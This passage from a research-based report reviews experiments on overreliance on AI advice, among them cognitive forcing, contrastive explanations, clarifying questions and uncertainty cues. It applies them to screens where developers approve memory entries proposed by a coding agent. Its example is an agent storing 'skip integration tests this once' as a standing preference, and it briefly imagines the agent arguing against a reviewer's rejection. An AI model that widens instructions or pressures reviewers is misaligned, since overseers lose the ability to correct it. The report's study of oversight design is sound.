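Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance on this choice. For the full decision, which included the replacement, the fall from 30% to 26% was not significant. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these meals than people without AI help. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that a compulsory first decision works better than a button.

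Overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient hardly changed (57% with forcing, 56% without). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. Forcing made people more reluctant to accept both correct and wrong suggestions, but the change was larger for wrong ones. On this rough calculation, $d'$, which measures how well people told correct suggestions from wrong ones, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5. Forcing may therefore have improved people's ability to tell them apart, as well as making people less willing to accept suggestions in general.

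Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Their trust in the system and their wish to use it again were slightly lower, but not significantly.

The researchers also divided people by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. Among high scorers, forcing cut the share who followed a wrong suggestion from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefited high scorers and that such designs could widen the gap between people. The difference between the groups may be smaller than this implies, because the share who chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong rose significantly in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers.

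The forcing designs in this experiment held back the suggestion, but an approval screen can't hold back the entry, because the entry is what the reviewer has to judge. A closer equivalent would show the developer's message first and ask, "Should the agent remember anything from this?" The developer would probably answer no before reading that they "prefer" to skip tests. But answering this question for every message would be tiresome, and the agent would lose much of its usefulness, which comes from noticing what to save.

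The evidence on order is also mixed, since the dermatology study found no detectable effect of order on final accuracy. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the rationale, and again afterward, would at least give the team useful data. If the program records both decisions, the team can see how often reviewers switch from rejection to approval after reading the rationale, then check a sample of those entries for faults. This requires no separate experiment, but reviewers who resent deciding twice may click anything the first time.

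### Reasons for and against

A rationale normally supports one conclusion. Under Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", as Warren and colleagues describe it, a system instead gives evidence for and against each possible outcome and recommends none of them. For the integration-tests entry, the screen might read:

- For saving: you asked the agent to skip the tests before this deployment.
- Against saving: you wrote "this once", and the reason you gave was a temporary outage.

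The developer would see the fault immediately if the agent had noticed it. But an agent that understood "this once" would probably not have proposed the entry, and one that missed the words can't list them as an objection. A second model given the entry and the source, but not the first agent's rationale, might have a better chance of finding the fault.

The closest supporting evidence comes from the experiment with law school admission questions, where ChatGPT-5's explanations discussed all four options and improved students' answers. But ChatGPT-5 also recommended an answer, so the experiment did not test evaluative AI as Miller proposed it.

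Required objections could also become as empty as promises to save time. "You may not always want this" applies to every preference, including "User prefers concise responses". A useful objection has to refer to something in the source, and the agent should be able to report that it found none. The format roughly doubles the reading, which isn't worthwhile for an eight-word entry whose source is just as short.

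### A question instead of a claim

The integration-tests entry is wrong about how long an instruction lasts, so the agent could ask the developer, "Always, or only today?" The developer knows the answer and can give it without having to find the error in a sentence the agent wrote.

Such questions can be used in two ways, which may have opposite effects. Some prompt people to examine a claim already in front of them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues, separate from their work on deceptive explanations, in which questions of this kind improved people's ability to recognize flawed claims. Clarifying questions instead collect information before the system writes its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested these and found a side effect.

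In one study, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each task listed three firm requirements. Half the participants received an AI response immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one response that met every requirement and two that each broke one. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether participants wanted to install it themselves, followed their answer, and recommended a plan that took two weeks.

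| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| $d'$ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| $c$ | 0.00 | −0.38 |

The last two rows, calculated from the acceptance rates, show little change in discrimination and a clear shift towards acceptance. Some of the shift was reasonable because, without questions, the system had picked preferences at random, which gave people good reason to change some responses that met every requirement. This doesn't justify accepting the faulty responses, which broke requirements that were still on the screen.

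People were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the response that a question had covered (60%, compared with 43% for faults elsewhere). They were also less likely to point out the fault when asking for changes. They seem to have assumed that the system had got installation right because they had just discussed it.

Similarly, suppose the developer answers "only when staging is down", and the agent writes "Skip all tests when staging is down". The entry includes the developer's condition but widens "integration tests" to "all tests". The developer may be less likely to notice the change after being asked such a sensible question.

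A program can avoid this risk by letting the developer's answer directly determine what is saved. The screen would show the developer's message and three buttons, "Every deployment", "Only today" and "Don't save". Each button would have a fixed result, and the developer would see the exact text before the program stores it, so the agent couldn't reword the answer later. "Only today" might save nothing, or save a note that expires at midnight. This works for a few common doubts, such as duration or scope, but it can't cover every fault. An agent that never considered the instruction temporary won't think to ask, so the program could ask about duration by default whenever an entry turns one message into a standing preference.

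### The difference from an alternative

A contrastive explanation gives a reason for one option over another. For the integration-tests proposal, the agent might write, "Save this as a standing preference instead of a one-time exception, because you asked to skip them today". Unlike the agent's original rationale, this wording names the alternative the developer should consider. The comparison also makes the reason look weaker, since a request to skip the tests today fits a one-time exception at least as well.

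Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested contrastive explanations with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2025). The AI suggested the best of seven exercises 71.4% of the time. Ordinary explanations listed the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations compared it with the exercise people would probably pick, as predicted by a model of typical human answers.

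People learned more from contrastive explanations. On later cases without AI help, those who had seen them chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI help. While people had the AI's help, accuracy did not differ significantly between contrastive and ordinary explanations (56% and 58%), and both groups followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time.

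The researchers think the design may have prevented a benefit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its suggestion with an even worse alternative, so the comparison could never point to the right answer. In the memory example, the alternative is the correct reading, which gives some reason to hope for a better result. But an agent could just as easily pick a weak alternative, such as "instead of never running any tests".

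Another group in this experiment made their own choice first, then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong suggestions 59% of the time, so deciding first did not show the protective effect it seemed to have in *To Trust or to Think*. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive. These participants also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the contrast before deciding.

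This matters for any screen that shows a rationale after the first decision. If the developer discarded the entry and the agent replied, "You discarded this, but you asked me to skip the tests today", the agent would be arguing against a judgment the developer had just made. A safer design would show the same rationale whatever the first decision was, and keep that decision unless the developer actively changed it.

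### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

The easiest measure to add is a permanent warning such as "The agent can misremember. Check before saving." A program could also show a confidence score or highlight doubtful words.

Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer two difficult law school admission questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then received advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw only the advice and its explanation. A second group also saw a reminder to verify the advice. A third saw highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, red for those below roughly 37% and pink for those between roughly 37% and 61%. The last group read an argument that never stated its answer, so they had to work it out.

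Martin-Boyle and colleagues write in their summary that a persistent disclaimer can be effective, and that highlighting and removing the direct answer reduced overreliance but often took extra time. Neither reliably improved appropriate reliance, which includes accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice.

One of Bo and colleagues' measures is the rate at which people adopted right advice they had initially disagreed with, divided by the same rate for wrong advice. This ratio can improve even when people have only become more cautious. For example, a reviewer who approves 85% of sound proposals and 40% of faulty ones has a ratio of about 2. A stricter reviewer who approves 60% and 15% has a ratio of 4, although both are equally good at telling sound proposals from faulty ones ($d'$ = 1.29). A team that used only this ratio to test warnings on proposed memories could mistake general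 caution for better judgment.

Bo and colleagues required participants to give a first answer partly because they thought unengaged participants would rely on the AI artificially often. Memory reviewers busy with other work may also be unengaged, so the warnings might affect them differently. Bo and colleagues also caution that people can stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes. On a memory screen, the same disclaimer would appear above both sound and faulty entries, so at best it would make reviewers warier of both.

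Highlighting words to which a language model assigned a low probability can miss errors in a proposed memory. The model can assign a high probability to "prefers" as the next word even though the user expressed no preference. Highlighting also can't show that an entry left out a qualifier such as "this once".

Reviewers may also rely on a score that doesn't predict accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the system's certainty did not predict whether it was right. Participants still used 62.6% of its predictions when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. Before a memory product shows a figure such as 0.92, its developers should check on labeled entries that high scores go with sound entries.

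A factual cue such as "Based on one message, sent today" might do better. A program can establish this without asking the agent, and it bears directly on whether a standing preference is justified. Many sound entries also come from one message, so the cue should prompt the developer to read the message rather than reject the entry outright.

### Missing context, skipped steps and hidden purposes

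Showing a source helps a reviewer only if the source isn't misleading. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the links came from a separate search system, and the researchers picked three at random for each question. An agent that chooses its own excerpt can leave out the words that matter, so the program should fetch the complete message from its own record, along with a few messages before and after it.

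An excerpt may still leave out context the reviewer needs. For example, the developer might have explained last week that staging would be down until Friday. A longer excerpt is more likely to include such details, but the reviewer is less likely to read all of it. For a rule that the agent drew from a long log or web page, the program could show the passage the rule came from and make the rest easy to open.

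Reviewers may also skip any step a designer adds. A 30-second wait before each of ten daily proposals would add five minutes a day, and people would probably look at something else while they waited. *To Trust or to Think* proposes using the most demanding designs only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. For memory, a fixed rule could select entries that remove a safeguard, apply to several people or allow the agent to delete things. It would select the entry about skipping tests but not "User prefers concise responses". The agent's confidence would be a poor basis for the choice, because the most harmful entries may be ones it is wrongly sure about.

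Leaving out the rationale can also hide the purpose of a useful entry, such as the note that a server runs on port 3001. The program can state the purpose without arguing for approval, as in "The agent will read this when it starts the development server". For the faulty entry, the program would display "The agent will read this before every deployment", and the developer would learn both what the entry is for and how broadly it applies.

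The table compares the formats. The ratings describe evidence from other tasks, since all of these uses for memory are untested.

| Format | Fault it may help to catch | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact entry, no rationale | A statement the reviewer knows to be false | Weak. Warren and colleagues found no loss of discrimination without explanations, but evidence was available | The purpose may be unclear, and the reviewer has to remember the source |
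| Entry beside its source | A dropped qualifier or a wrong speaker | Moderate. Sources reduced overreliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though a more detailed display in *PaperTrail* did not change editing | A few seconds for a short excerpt, more for a long one |
| Judgment first, rationale later or on request | A fault that a persuasive rationale would hide | Moderate but mixed. Overreliance fell in *To Trust or to Think*, with no gain in overall accuracy | An extra step and a more complex screen |
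| Reasons for and against | An entry broader than its evidence | Weak and indirect | More reading, and objections that may be empty |
| A question such as "Always, or only today?" | A wrong duration or scope | Mixed. Clarifying questions increased acceptance of faulty responses in Zheng and colleagues' experiment | One answer per proposal, and possibly less scrutiny of the final entry |
| Contrast with an alternative | An exception recorded as a preference | Discouraging so far. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues found more learning but no less overreliance | Depends on a fair alternative, and can feel like criticism if it follows the reviewer's own decision |
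| Warnings and uncertainty cues | A doubtful fact, but not a missing word | Mixed. Some cues reduced overreliance without reliably improving appropriate reliance | Extra time for some cues, and warnings that people learn to ignore |
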